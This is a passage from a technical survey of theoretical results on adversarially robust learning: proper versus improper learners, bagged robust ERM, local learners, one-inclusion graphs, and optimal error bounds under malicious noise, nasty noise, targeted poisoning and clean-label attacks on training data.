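1. Suppose the smoothed classifier is wrong at some z within distance r of x. Then h is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z.
2. That ball lies inside the larger perturbation set of x. In n dimensions, it fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))ⁿ of the larger set's volume.
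3. A finite set of points inside the larger perturbation set is enough to detect any error region of that size. The lemma for finite perturbation sets then applies. The learner does not need to know these points, because only the proof uses them.

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples is of order (d(log d + n log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε. The term n log(1 + 1/γ) can be large. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, n = 3,072, and with γ = 0.1 the term is about 7,400. The improper learners of Hanneke and Shaeiri do not need tolerance, and their bounds do not include this term. The almost proper learner has the advantage of calling RERM once and keeping a single hypothesis.

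The smoothing step is necessary in general. The same paper constructs a class of VC dimension 1 that no fully proper learner can learn, even with tolerance. The construction replaces each private point with an infinite sequence that converges to the centre. A hypothesis that fails at the centre c is wrong at c + r/p, c + r/p², c + r/p³, …, where p is a prime number assigned to that hypothesis alone. Different primes give different sequences, so the hypotheses still share no errors. Since the errors come arbitrarily close to c, the hypothesis is not robust there at any radius. Weakening the test-time adversary therefore doesn't help a proper learner, but a majority vote over a small ball removes the whole sequence because the sequence has zero volume. Earlier work showed that, for classes that meet certain geometric conditions, RERM succeeds under tolerance without smoothing.

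### Unlabelled examples

In the hard tasks, the learner lacks information about which inputs occur. Unlabelled data provide that information and are often easy to collect. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) studies learners that receive both labelled and unlabelled examples. In the realizable case, the number of labelled examples they need depends on the largest number of inputs whose entire perturbation sets the class can label in every possible way. Montasser and colleagues had ruled out this dimension for supervised learning. The dimension never exceeds d and can be far smaller. In the class with private points it is 0, because no hypothesis outputs 0 on a whole perturbation set. An improper learner then needs very few labels, if it also has about as many unlabelled examples as a supervised learner would need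 labelled ones.

Proper learners still fail when they are also given unlabelled examples. Every label in the hard tasks is 1, so a labelled example is no more informative than an unlabelled one, and the earlier count applies to the total number of examples. For any fixed numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples, Attias and colleagues again obtain a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They state the theorem for a class of VC dimension 0, which must be a slip, since such a class has only one member and a proper learner would return it. The class constructed in their proof has VC dimension 1.

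A proper learner can succeed if it knows exactly which inputs can occur. It discards every hypothesis that gives two different answers within the perturbation set of some possible input, then minimises ordinary errors among the rest. In the three-point example, a learner that knows the inputs are 0 and 10 discards h₀ and h₁₀ and returns h₂₀. Attias and colleagues show that this method works for any class in which the number described above is finite. A finite unlabelled sample cannot replace this knowledge, because an input that never appears in the sample may still be possible.

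### What the theorem implies for adversarial training

Adversarial training, the most successful practical defence, alternates between searching for a perturbation of each training example that raises the network's loss and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed examples. This approximates RERM over the networks of one architecture, and Hanneke and Shaeiri treat RERM as its formal counterpart. Adversarial training always outputs a network of that architecture, so it is a proper learner for that class. The theorem would also apply to any other method that trains a single network of that architecture.

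However, the theorem shows only that there are classes on which every proper learner fails. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any interesting class of neural networks is one of them. Their construction depends on leaving the constant 1 out of the class, and almost any architecture can represent a constant. If we add the constant 1 to the three-point class, the VC dimension stays at 1, and a proper learner can succeed by always returning the constant. RERM is still not guaranteed to succeed. After seeing only the example 0, it may return h₁₀, h₂₀ or the constant, since all three fit the example perfectly. For a flexible architecture, much therefore depends on which of the many well-fitting networks the training procedure finds, and a theorem about all proper learners cannot establish which one that is.

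Whether a learner is proper also depends on the class it is compared against. A vote of ten networks is improper relative to the architecture of each network, but a suitable larger architecture can represent the vote as one network. Training the larger network is improper relative to the smaller class, so the impossibility theorem for that class does not apply. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest a similar link between voting and very large networks, though they do not prove an equivalence.

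The infinite form of the result also cannot apply to digital images. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a small image can change by up to 8 steps in either direction, the image has at most 17^3072 perturbations. Because this number is finite, RERM succeeds for any architecture of finite VC dimension, given enough data. But the lemma for finite perturbation sets allows the amount of data needed to grow by roughly the base-2 logarithm of this number, which is about 12,600. Requiring a proper learner could therefore still greatly increase the data needed in practice, although no one has shown that it does for real architectures.

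Experiments are consistent with such a disadvantage. Adversarially trained networks often have a much higher robust error on new images than on their training images, even when the gap in ordinary error is small. Further training can lower the robust training loss while making robust performance on new images worse, which researchers call robust overfitting. There are other possible explanations, though, because robust learning can need more examples than ordinary learning even without a restriction to proper learners. As Montasser and colleagues note, Schmidt and colleagues found a family of distributions, each a mixture of two Gaussians in n dimensions, for which ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples and robust learning needs at least on the order of √n/log n.

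A more direct test would be to train several networks adversarially on different subsamples and compare their vote with a single network trained on all the data. Hanneke and Shaeiri propose combining networks this way but leave open whether it would reduce robust overfitting.

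## Learners that see perturbations only through the training points

A majority vote can withstand an adversary even when every hypothesis in the vote fails against it. In 2026, Montasser and, independently, Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that learning with such votes needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. Their learners get information about the adversary only from the perturbation sets of the training points, and they access the hypothesis class only by calling RERM. Each restriction has its own impossibility theorem, one about how much information a learner has about the adversary and one about the number of RERM calls.

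### Voting over random subsamples

Bagging trains one classifier on each of many random subsamples and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each training example independently with probability 1/2 and run RERM on the examples that remain. The idealised form of their learner runs RERM on all 2^n subsets of the n examples. Montasser instead draws each subsample with replacement, so it can contain the same example more than once.

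The vote makes the adversary's task harder, because the adversary needs one perturbation that at least half of the hypotheses get wrong, rather than one that only a single hypothesis has to get wrong.

Montasser's proof shows why such perturbations are rare. Suppose we pick one perturbation of each input before drawing the training sample. Classifying the picked points correctly is an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most d, and RERM solves it because a hypothesis that is right on all of U(x) is also right at the picked point. We can pick the perturbation that RERM gets wrong most often over random training samples, since that choice depends on the distribution but not on the particular sample. So for most inputs, only a small share of the RERMs trained on these samples misclassify even the worst perturbation. Each RERM may still be wrong somewhere in U(x), but the location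 of the error varies with the training sample.

The class with private points, on which proper learners fail, is an example. Within one block of that class, no two hypotheses are wrong at the same point, so the adversary can make the majority vote wrong only if a single hypothesis gets at least half the votes. A hypothesis that is not robust on two training examples gets votes only from subsets that omit both, which are at most a quarter of all subsets.

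### Counting the errors

Hanneke and Shaeiri turn this idea into a short counting proof. Take any n + 1 examples that some hypothesis fits robustly. Leave out each example in turn, hold the vote over the other n, and check whether the vote is robust on the example left out. Let q be the number of times it is not. Then q is at most 60d, whatever the class, the sample and the perturbation sets:

1. For each failure i, fix a perturbation zᵢ of the left-out example that the vote gets wrong. Half of all subsets of the n + 1 examples omit example i, and these are the subsets that voted. At least half of them produced a hypothesis that is wrong at zᵢ, so at least a quarter of all subsets did.
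2. On average, a subset's hypothesis is therefore wrong at a quarter or more of the q fixed perturbations. This requires at least 1/16 of the subsets to produce hypotheses that are wrong at q/5 or more of them. If fewer did, the average would be below a quarter.
3. On q points, with q ≥ d, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of right and wrong answers, where e ≈ 2.718. So some single pattern, with at least q/5 errors, comes from at least a fraction 1/(16(eq/d)^d) of the subsets.
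4. If a subset contains example i, its hypothesis is right on the whole perturbation set of that example, including zᵢ. A subset can therefore produce the pattern only if it omits every example at which the pattern has an error. At most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of the subsets omit that many given examples.

The last two steps imply that

2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that it fails for every d once q reaches 60d.

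The vote ignores the order of the examples, so a fresh test example is no different from one that we leave out of a sample of n + 1. The expected robust risk after n examples is therefore at most

60d / (n + 1).

For d = 1, 6,000 examples are enough to bring it down to 1%. A class with d = 1 produces at most q + 1 patterns on q points, and using this number in the third step lowers the constant from 60 to 48.

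The perturbation sets matter only in the fourth step, and their size does not affect the count. The guarantee for the vote therefore does not have the factor of about 12,600 that the guarantee for a single RERM allows on small images.

### Rates with and without a perfect hypothesis

A bound on the expected risk does not determine the probability that an unlucky sample gives a bad classifier. To control that probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri take a separate vote over the first t examples for every t from about n/4 to n − 1, and then take a majority vote of those votes. The final vote can be wrong at a point only if at least half of the earlier votes are wrong there, so its robust risk is at most twice their average. This gives the realizable rate, of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

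In the agnostic case, a simple majority discards too much, because it matters how close each vote was. The learner therefore records the share of hypotheses that answer 1 at each point and averages these shares over different values of t. It uses the last third of the sample to choose how large the share must be for the final classifier to answer 1. If the best hypothesis in the class has robust risk R*, the learner's risk exceeds R* by at most a constant times

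√(R*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

When R* is zero, only the second term remains, which gives the realizable rate. In general, the learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, which also matches ordinary learning up to a constant factor. Montasser obtains the same realizable rate, but an agnostic bound with an extra factor of log² n.

The earlier bound of Montasser and colleagues, from 2019, can be exponential in d because it depends on the dual VC dimension, d*. This dimension swaps the roles of inputs and hypotheses, so it is the size of the largest set of hypotheses for which every combination of outputs occurs at some input. Thresholds on a line have d* = 1, because the higher of two thresholds never outputs 1 where the lower one outputs 0. In half-spaces, d* is about equal to d, but in some classes it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1.

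Their 2019 learner runs RERM on every subset of the sample of a certain size proportional to d. It then applies boosting, which builds a vote by repeatedly adding a hypothesis that does well where the current vote does badly. It stops when at least 5/9 of the voters are right at every perturbation of every training point. A random selection of about d* voters still has a majority for the right answer at all those points. Each voter depends on about d examples, so about d·d* examples determine the whole classifier, and a classifier determined by so few examples cannot overfit much. The resulting bound is of order d·d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10, d·d* can be as large as 20,470, while the new bounds have 10 in place of this product.

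### How many RERM calls a vote needs

No computer can run RERM on all 2^n subsets of a realistic sample, but a random selection of subsets is enough if it closely reproduces the vote shares at every input simultaneously. Montasser's learner therefore makes on the order of d* + log(1/δ) calls to RERM, compared with n^d for the 2019 learner. These calls can also run in parallel, whereas boosting rounds must run one after another.

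Ordinary learning needs far fewer calls. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, prove that three are always enough in the realizable case. The learner splits the sample into three equal parts, picks for each part any hypothesis that fits it without error, and takes the majority vote of the three hypotheses. No fixed number of calls is always enough for robust learning. In Montasser's theorem, 2^(d+1) − 2 calls are too few, and this number is one less than the largest possible d*.

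The construction behind this theorem is easiest to follow for d = 1, where d* is 3 and two calls are too few. The class contains a huge number of hypotheses, and at every point the adversary can use, at most one of them differs from the rest. Each example's label is the answer that most hypotheses give throughout its perturbation set. Every hypothesis other than the target gives a different answer somewhere in that set with probability 2999/3000, so it fails on almost every example. The target always matches the label there, so its robust risk is zero.

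Suppose the two calls return f₁ and f₂. The class has a point u where f₁ is the only dissenter from the answer 1, and a point v where f₂ is the only dissenter from the answer 0:

| Point | f₁ | f₂ | All other hypotheses, including the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The learner cannot distinguish u from v, because f₁ returns 0 at both and f₂ returns 1 at both. The correct labels differ, however, because the adversary can move an input labelled 1 to u and an input labelled 0 to v. If the learner gives both points the same label, it misclassifies the inputs with the other label, and if it gives them different labels, it has an even chance of getting both wrong. Its expected robust risk is about 1/2 in either case.

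The learner can't tell from the training examples what kind each point is. The input space consists of many separate blocks, each with its own copy of every kind of point in a random order. A test example almost always comes from a block with no training examples.

A third hypothesis removes the difficulty, because at most one of three different hypotheses disagrees with the other two at any point, so their majority vote is correct everywhere. For larger d, up to 2^d − 1 hypotheses can disagree with the rest at a point. If the calls return twice that number, the proof splits them into two equal groups and uses the groups as it used f₁ and f₂. If the calls return one more than that, the hypotheses that disagree with the rest are always a minority.

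A learner that knew the class could solve these tasks without calls or data by giving every point the answer that most hypotheses give. The tasks are therefore hard only because the learner's access to the class is restricted.

The theorem holds for every sample size but uses a different class for each. For d = 1 and ten examples, the class has about 1.8 × 10^38 hypotheses, and about 3,000 wrong hypotheses fit the sample by chance. With 12 examples from the same task, the expected number of wrong ones that fit is 1/3000, so a single RERM call almost always returns the target. More data can therefore replace calls on any one of these classes, but no sample size is enough for all of them.

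### Local learners

In the theorem about RERM calls, the learner may know the whole perturbation map, which assigns a set U(x) to every input x, but it does not know the class. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) instead study local learners in *Adversarially Robust Learning*. A local learner knows the whole class, but it knows the perturbation map only at the training points. For each training example, it receives x, the label y and the set U(x).

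Adversarial training is local because it searches only for perturbations of training examples. The 2019 learner is also local. Randomised smoothing is not, because it perturbs the test input and classifies it by a vote over the noisy copies.

Montasser and colleagues prove that local learners can be far from optimal:

*There is an input space and a hypothesis class such that, for every local learner and every sample size m, some perturbation map makes the learner fail with m examples, although a non-local learner succeeds under the same map with no examples.*

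The input space has infinitely many columns, each with an upper, a middle and a lower point. Every hypothesis labels all upper points 1 and all lower points 0, and the class contains a hypothesis for every possible labelling of the middle points. In each column, a coin toss decides whether the adversary can move the upper point or the lower point to the middle.

The test distribution is uniform over the upper and lower points of the first 3m columns. A local learner that has seen an example from a column knows how the coin fell there, but m examples come from at most m columns. In each of the others:

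1. The learner's classifier gives the middle point some answer, which is wrong with probability 1/2.
2. If the answer is wrong, the adversary can use the middle point against one of the two inputs in that column. The classifier therefore loses a quarter of the column's probability on average.

At least two thirds of the columns are unseen, so the expected robust risk is at least 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. As in the no-free-lunch proof, some outcome of the coin tosses gives a risk at least as high as this average, and that outcome is the hard perturbation map.

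A learner that knows the map can give each middle point the label of the one input the adversary can move there. The resulting classifier has zero robust risk and belongs to the class, so the learner needs no examples and can be proper.

Whether a map is hard depends on the learner. A local learner that always answers 1 at unseen middle points does perfectly if the adversary can only move upper points. But a local learner that tosses a coin for each unseen middle point has an expected robust risk of at least 1/6 under every map in the construction.

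### A graph of all data sets

Montasser and colleagues also construct a non-local learner that is close to optimal for every class and every perturbation map. It extends the one-inclusion graph of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, a method for ordinary learning.

The ordinary graph is built from n − 1 training inputs and one test input. Its vertices are the labellings that the class can produce on these n inputs, and an edge joins two labellings that differ on exactly one input. The learner gives each edge a direction in advance. If the training labels do not determine the test label, the two possible labellings form an edge, and the learner predicts the label that the edge points to. The learner can choose the directions so that at most d edges leave any vertex. It therefore makes at most d errors in total when each of the n inputs serves once as the test input.

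An adversary breaks this method because the learner sees a perturbation z instead of the original test input x. Two perturbations of the same x can lead to different graphs, and the learner may give them different answers.

The global one-inclusion graph avoids this by including all data sets at once. Each vertex is a data set of n labelled examples that some hypothesis fits robustly. An edge joins two data sets that share n − 1 examples if the two remaining examples have opposite labels and a common perturbation z. The edge's direction determines how the learner labels z after training on the n − 1 shared examples. If z could only have come from inputs with one label, there is no edge, and the learner returns that label.

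In a given data set, the examples with at least one outgoing edge are the ones on which the learner is not robust when they are left out. If no data set has more than k such examples, the learner's expected robust risk after n − 1 examples is at most k/n. The learner uses the edge directions that make k as small as possible.

To see that this is nearly the best any learner can do, use another learner A to choose the directions. For a data set of 2n examples, train A on n random draws from it. For each example t, let p be the probability that A is not robust on t, given that t was not drawn. If p is below 1/2, point the edges at t towards this data set.

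Without their differing examples, the two data sets joined by an edge are the same, so A trains on the same data in both cases. It cannot give z both labels, so its two error probabilities add up to at least 1. This is the two-target argument again, with data sets in place of targets. At least one end of each edge therefore has p of at least 1/2, and the edge can be directed away from that end. Only examples with p of at least 1/2 then have outgoing edges, and if A has a low robust risk, there are few of them.

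The graph learner's worst-case expected robust risk with 2n − 1 examples is at most four times that of any other learner with n examples. If some learner guarantees a risk of at most 1% with 1,000 examples, the graph learner guarantees at most 4% with 1,999. In the column construction, no two inputs with opposite labels share a perturbation, so the graph has no edges and the graph learner makes no errors, even without training data.

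The graph also defines a dimension, which is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph, however we direct its edges, contains a data set with outgoing edges at n/3 or more of its examples. A class is robustly learnable under a given map exactly when this dimension is finite. In the realizable case, the number of examples needed is proportional to the dimension divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors.

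Montasser and colleagues conjectured that the dimension is at most a constant times d, and Montasser proved this in 2026 as a consequence of the bound for bagging. Montasser and colleagues also proposed a simpler quantity, the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has an edge at every example of every data set. Hanneke and Shaeiri list it as an open problem whether this quantity gives the right number of examples for each class and map.

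### Bagging is local too

Bagged RERM is a local learner if it breaks ties without using the perturbation sets of points outside the training sample. RERM counts a hypothesis's robust errors on a subsample using only the perturbation sets of the points in that subsample. Other perturbation sets could affect its output only through the choice between equally good hypotheses. Hanneke and Shaeiri's guarantee holds for any fixed rule that makes this choice from the subsample alone, so the learner can use a fixed order of preference among the hypotheses. The agnostic version is also local, because it chooses its voting threshold on training examples.

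A local learner therefore achieves the optimal rate. This doesn't contradict the theorem that local learners can be far from optimal, because the class in the column construction has infinite VC dimension, so the bound 60d/(n + 1) doesn't limit the error for that class.

They are also consistent when the class is finite. If we keep only k columns, the VC dimension is k, and bagging needs at most on the order of k/ε examples. No local learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor, although a learner that knows the map needs no examples. The lower bound for local learners is not a published theorem, but it follows from the same construction with an uneven distribution. Suppose there are 101 columns, one with probability 0.92 and 100 that share the remaining 0.08 equally. After 800 examples, each of the 100 rare columns has a 53% chance of being unseen. For some map, a local learner's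 expected robust risk is then at least 0.08 × 0.53 × 1/4, which is slightly above 1%. The guarantee for bagging reaches 1% only at about 606,000 examples, but both sample sizes grow in proportion to k/ε.

The rate d/ε is the best possible guarantee that covers every perturbation map, because one of those maps is U(x) = {x}, under which robust learning is ordinary learning. Knowing the map in advance cannot improve that guarantee, and can help only when the map makes the task easier than ordinary learning, as the maps in the column construction do.

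Even then, a local learner loses little if it can infer what matters about the other perturbation sets from the ones it has seen. Montasser and colleagues give an example with half-spaces whose boundaries pass through the origin in an infinite-dimensional space. The adversary can change all but k coordinates of an input by any amount. The VC dimension is infinite, but a learner that ignores the changeable coordinates needs only about k examples for a fixed ε. RERM ignores them too, even though it doesn't know the perturbation map in advance, because a half-space that gives any weight to a changeable coordinate is not robust on any training example. RERM therefore rejects all such half-spaces after seeing one example.

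The usual perturbation sets for images are also regular, because one formula, such as a maximum change per pixel, describes them all. A designer can use this formula at test time, as in randomised smoothing. The proof of the theorem about local learners relies on perturbation sets that vary unpredictably from one column to the next, so the theorem does not show that adversarial training loses anything by ignoring the formula at test time.

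## Deterministic and randomised learners under attacks on the training data

An adversary may corrupt the training sample instead of the test input, and the learner is then judged by its ordinary error. Randomness matters more in this setting than in those covered so far. Earlier, when no data could separate the two dictators, a coin toss lowered a symmetric learner's risk from 1 to 1/2. Under one attack on training data, an adversary can push any deterministic learner's error close to 1 on a task where a randomised learner stays close to the best possible error.

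Theorists study four main kinds of attack:

| Attack | What the adversary does to the sample | Does it know the test input? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | Replaces a random fraction η of the examples | No |
| Nasty noise | Sees the sample, then replaces a fraction η of its choice | No |
| Targeted poisoning | Sees the sample, then replaces a fraction η of its choice | Yes |
| Correctly labelled additions | Sees the sample, then adds examples with the target's labels | Depends on the model |

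In the first three, the replacements may have any input and any label.

### An input with contradictory labels

Suppose the malicious noise rate is 0.1 and two targets differ only at one input, x\*, which has probability 1/9. In a sample of 1,000, about 900 examples are clean, and about 100 of those are copies of x\* with the correct label. The adversary makes the other 100 or so examples copies of x\* with the opposite label. Whichever target is true, the learner sees x\* about 100 times with each label.

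A classifier with a fixed answer at x\* has an error of 1/9 (about 0.111) on one of the two targets, while one that tosses a fresh coin each time it classifies x\* has an error of 1/18 (about 0.056) on both. By the two-target argument, no learner can get below 1/18 on both.

For a general noise rate η, the same construction gives x\* a probability of η/(1 − η). This is the optimal error for deterministic classifiers, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) achieves it. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that randomised classifiers can achieve half of it,

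½ · η/(1 − η),

up to an extra ε, for every class of finite VC dimension d. The learner needs on the order of d/ε² examples. In 1999, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had reached only 6/7 of the deterministic optimum with a sample proportional to d. The older *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* states the gain as a tolerable noise rate. To keep the error at ε, a deterministic classifier can tolerate noise up to ε/(1 + ε), and a randomised one up to 2ε/(1 + 2ε). For ε = 0.1, these rates are 9.1% and 16.7%.

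The guarantee requires the classifier itself to be random. A learner that tosses one coin during training and then fixes its answer at x\* also has an expected error of 0.056, but half the time it returns a classifier with an error of 0.111. This distinction matters only when some single input has high probability. Otherwise, the learner can toss a coin for each input in advance and keep the results, and the errors average out to almost the same rate. Blanc's bounds therefore improve on the old ones even for deterministic classifiers when there are no such inputs.

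The learner must also flip its coin after the adversary has committed to its choices. An adversary who knew the outcome at x\* and could still choose the target would force an error of 0.111.

### How the learner reaches the optimum

Blanc's learner looks for a classifier that meets one condition for every candidate target c in the class:

*The classifier's expected number of errors on the examples that agree with c is at most half the number of examples that contradict c.*

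In a sample of n examples, the (1 − η)n clean ones all agree with the true target, so at most about ηn examples contradict it. The classifier's error rate on the clean examples is therefore at most (ηn/2) / ((1 − η)n), which is the optimal value, and the learner does not need to identify which examples are clean.

It isn't obvious that one classifier can meet the condition for every candidate. A minimax theorem shows that one can if, for each probability distribution over candidates, some classifier meets the condition on average. Suppose 60% of the candidates answer 1 at some input and the classifier answers 1 there with probability q.

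1. If the label in the sample is 1, the condition holds on average when 0.6(1 − q) ≤ 0.4/2, so q must be at least 2/3.
2. If the label is 0, it holds when 0.4q ≤ 0.6/2, so q must be at most 3/4.

Blanc's classifier takes the majority answer of seven randomly drawn candidates with probability 16/19, and otherwise the answer of a single one. This gives q of about 0.69 in this example, while always using a single candidate would give q = 0.6, which is too low. The same method works for every other split. Blanc proves that random mixtures of class members cannot reach the optimum in general, so the learner has to be improper.

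### When the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt

Nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, lets the adversary also remove the most informative examples. ERM then has an error of up to 2η. As Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, explain, it may be wrong on ηn of the clean examples that remain and also on all ηn that the adversary removed. No deterministic classifier can improve on 2η in general. Blanc gives the optimal errors for randomised ones:

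| Noise model | Deterministic | Randomised | At η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 0.111 and 0.056 |
| Nasty, input distribution unknown | 2η | 3η/2 | 0.2 and 0.15 |
| Nasty, input distribution known | 2η | η | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Nasty, labels only | 2η | η | 0.2 and 0.1 |

The 3η/2 is the sum of η/2 and η. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, had shown how to turn a learner with error τ under malicious noise into one with error of about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. With the optimal τ, the first term is η/2.

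Blanc's lower bound shows that an adversary can cause both parts of the error at once. One input of probability η appears with contradictory labels, which adds η/2 to any learner's error. A second input, also of probability η, almost disappears from the sample, and its few remaining copies have the wrong label. The learner can't tell this input from many rare inputs with correct labels, so it gets the second input wrong, which adds another η to the error.

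Given the input distribution, a learner could detect that an input which should make up 10% of the sample is nearly missing. For each candidate target, Blanc's learner for this case estimates how many examples the adversary must have changed if that candidate is the true one, and allows the classifier that much error against the candidate. A separate sample of clean, unlabelled inputs is enough for the estimate. Klivans and colleagues achieve the same error in polynomial time if the learner can call ERM as a subroutine. Blanc had left open whether this was possible.

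Even then, the error cannot fall below η. Suppose two targets differ at an input of probability 2η. The adversary can relabel half of that input's copies in the training data, so the learner sees both labels equally often whichever target is correct.

ERM is optimal among deterministic learners under malicious noise, nasty noise and label noise, but no single randomised learner is optimal for all three. Suppose that an input makes up 30% of the sample, with label 1 in two thirds of its appearances and label 0 in the rest. Under malicious noise at rate 0.1, the true label may be 1, and the classifier must then answer 1 with probability at least 3/4 to reach the optimal error. Under label noise at rate 0.2, the true label may be 0, and the classifier must answer 1 with probability at most 2/3. No probability meets both conditions, so a designer who wants the best guarantee has to decide in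 advance which attack to expect.

### Attacks aimed at one test input

In targeted poisoning, the adversary sees the test example before changing the training sample. Earlier work required the poisoned fraction η to shrink to zero as the sample grew. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022), Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues determined the optimal error for a constant η. In the realizable case, the optimal error is dη, up to a constant factor.

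The lower bound also holds for randomised learners, even if the adversary never sees their random bits. For example, let η = 0.01 and n = 10,000, so that the adversary can change 100 training examples. Suppose that the class can label 11 inputs in every possible way, and that ten of them have probability 0.005 each and the eleventh has the rest. If the test input is one of the ten, the sample contains about 50 copies of it, and the adversary replaces them all with copies of the eleventh input. The learner then has no information about the test input's label and, if a coin toss decided that label, is wrong half the time. Its error is therefore at least about 10 × 0.005 × 1/2, or 2.5%.

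A deterministic learner can match this bound up to a constant factor. It splits the 10,000 examples into 300 blocks, trains a classifier on each block and takes a majority vote. The adversary can spoil at most 100 blocks, so the vote is wrong only if at least 50 of the 300 classifiers would have been wrong without any attack. The probability of that is at most six times the average error of one classifier. Each block contains about 1/(3η) examples, so the average error is of order dη.

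In the agnostic case, Hanneke and colleagues found that the adversary can drive any deterministic learner's error close to 1, even when η is only of order 1/√n. For example, if there is a single input whose label is a fair coin toss, the best possible error is 1/2. Suppose the learner predicts the majority label among 10,000 examples. The number of 1s has a standard deviation of 50, so the adversary can make the wrong label the majority about 99% of the time by changing 117 labels (1.17% of the sample). This relies on the same concentration of measure that turned small error regions into large ones earlier.

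A randomised learner avoids this by changing its probability of answering 1 gradually. Suppose this probability rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the share of 1s in the sample goes from 1/2 − √η to 1/2 + √η, here from 0.39 to 0.61. The adversary can shift the share by only 0.0117, which shifts the probability by about 0.054. The learner's error is then about 0.55 instead of 0.99.

A more gradual rise would weaken the adversary further, but the learner would then answer too randomly on inputs where one label is more common. Chornomaz and colleagues show that √η is the best compromise. A learner that does well without poisoning must go from almost always answering 0 to almost always answering 1 within an interval of width about 2√η. Somewhere in this interval, a shift of order η must change the probability of answering 1 by order √η, and the adversary attacks there.

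With d such inputs, the adversary can target only copies of the test input and corrupt a fraction of about dη of them. The optimal excess error over the best hypothesis is therefore of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and η = 0.0001, √(dη) is about 0.03, while the realizable rate dη is 0.001. A proper learner achieves this agnostic rate by drawing a hypothesis from the class with a probability that falls exponentially with its number of training errors.

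### Random bits that the adversary can see

Chornomaz and colleagues prove that for every randomised learner with a guarantee against an adversary who doesn't see its random bits, there is another learner with the same guarantee against an adversary who sees them before poisoning the sample. Seeing the bits therefore doesn't necessarily let the adversary push the error close to 1 again, even though a randomised learner is deterministic once its bits are fixed.

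The second learner uses the same randomness for every possible sample. In the coin example, it draws one number u between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if the probability computed from the sample exceeds u. The adversary sees u, but it can turn a right answer into a wrong one only if u lies within 0.054 of the computed probability. On average over u, the error is still about 0.55. If the learner instead tossed a separate coin for every possible sample, the adversary could search the nearby samples for one whose coin gave the wrong answer.

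For each value of u, the adversary still almost always wins on some distribution. But it has to choose the distribution before u is drawn, and only a few values of u are bad for any given distribution. If it could choose afterwards, the impossibility for deterministic learners would apply.

### Correct labels that mislead

In a clean-label attack, the adversary knows the test input and adds only correctly labelled examples to the training data. Johny (2026) notes in *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* that Blum, Hanneke, Qian and Shao showed in 2021 that half-spaces are not learnable under such an attack unless the learner is allowed to decline to answer.

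The following construction, derived for this comparison, shows why randomness doesn't help. The inputs lie on a sphere in three dimensions, and the clean ones are spread evenly over one small circle. The target is a half-space that gives one label to the circle and the cap inside it, and the other label to the rest of the sphere. Without an attack, one example reveals the label of every test input.

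Given a test input x on the circle, the adversary adds the mirror image of every training example. These images lie on a second circle that touches the first only at x, and the target gives the second circle the opposite label. The learner can't tell which of the two equal circles is clean, but x has the clean circle's label. If the circle and its label are chosen at random, every learner is wrong at x at least half the time, whether or not the adversary sees the learner's random bits. This includes the support vector machine, which is optimal for half-spaces on clean data.

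Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, study a weaker adversary. This "monotone" adversary sees the n clean examples and adds correctly labelled ones, but the test input is a fresh draw that it cannot foresee. Several learners that are optimal on clean data lose their guarantees:

| Learner | Error on clean data | Error that the adversary can force |
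|---|---|---|
| One-inclusion graph | d/n | 1/4, with n additions and d = 1 |
| Majority votes over large subsamples | d/n | (d/n) log(n/d), with a constant number of additions |
| ERM | (d/n) log(n/d) | (d/n) log(n/d), with any number of additions |

Except for the 1/4, the entries omit constant factors and describe the worst class of VC dimension d. ERM keeps its guarantee because any hypothesis that fits the enlarged sample also fits the clean part, and the usual bound applies to that part alone.

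The attack on votes makes most voters err on the same inputs. Suppose the target labels every input 0 and the sample usually misses some set T of d inputs. For each such set, the domain contains a marker, an extra input that never occurs in test data. The adversary adds a few copies of the marker for T, correctly labelled 0. The only wrong hypotheses that also label this marker 0 are 1,000 near-copies of a hypothesis that errs exactly on T. Each voter is an ERM that picks at random among the hypotheses that fit its subsample, so if the subsample contains the marker, the voter errs on T with probability 1000/1001. Most subsamples contain the marker, so most voters make the same error. Majority-of-three, which is optimal on clean data, fails after about six additions.

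### Whether exchangeable data are the reason

Larsen and colleagues attribute these failures to the learners' reliance on exchangeability, which means that swapping the test example with a training example does not change the joint distribution of the data. The guarantee for the one-inclusion graph uses exchangeability to turn the graph's limit of d errors in total into a limit on its average error. The added examples violate exchangeability because the adversary chose them after seeing the clean examples and none of them can be the test input. Shuffling the sample, which is part of the model, removes only the order of the examples, so it does not restore exchangeability.

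If the adversary must choose its additions without seeing the clean sample, the clean examples and the test example remain exchangeable. The one-inclusion graph then has an expected error of at most d/(n + 1), however many examples the adversary adds. The harm to this learner therefore comes from additions that depend on the clean sample, not from extra data drawn from the wrong distribution.

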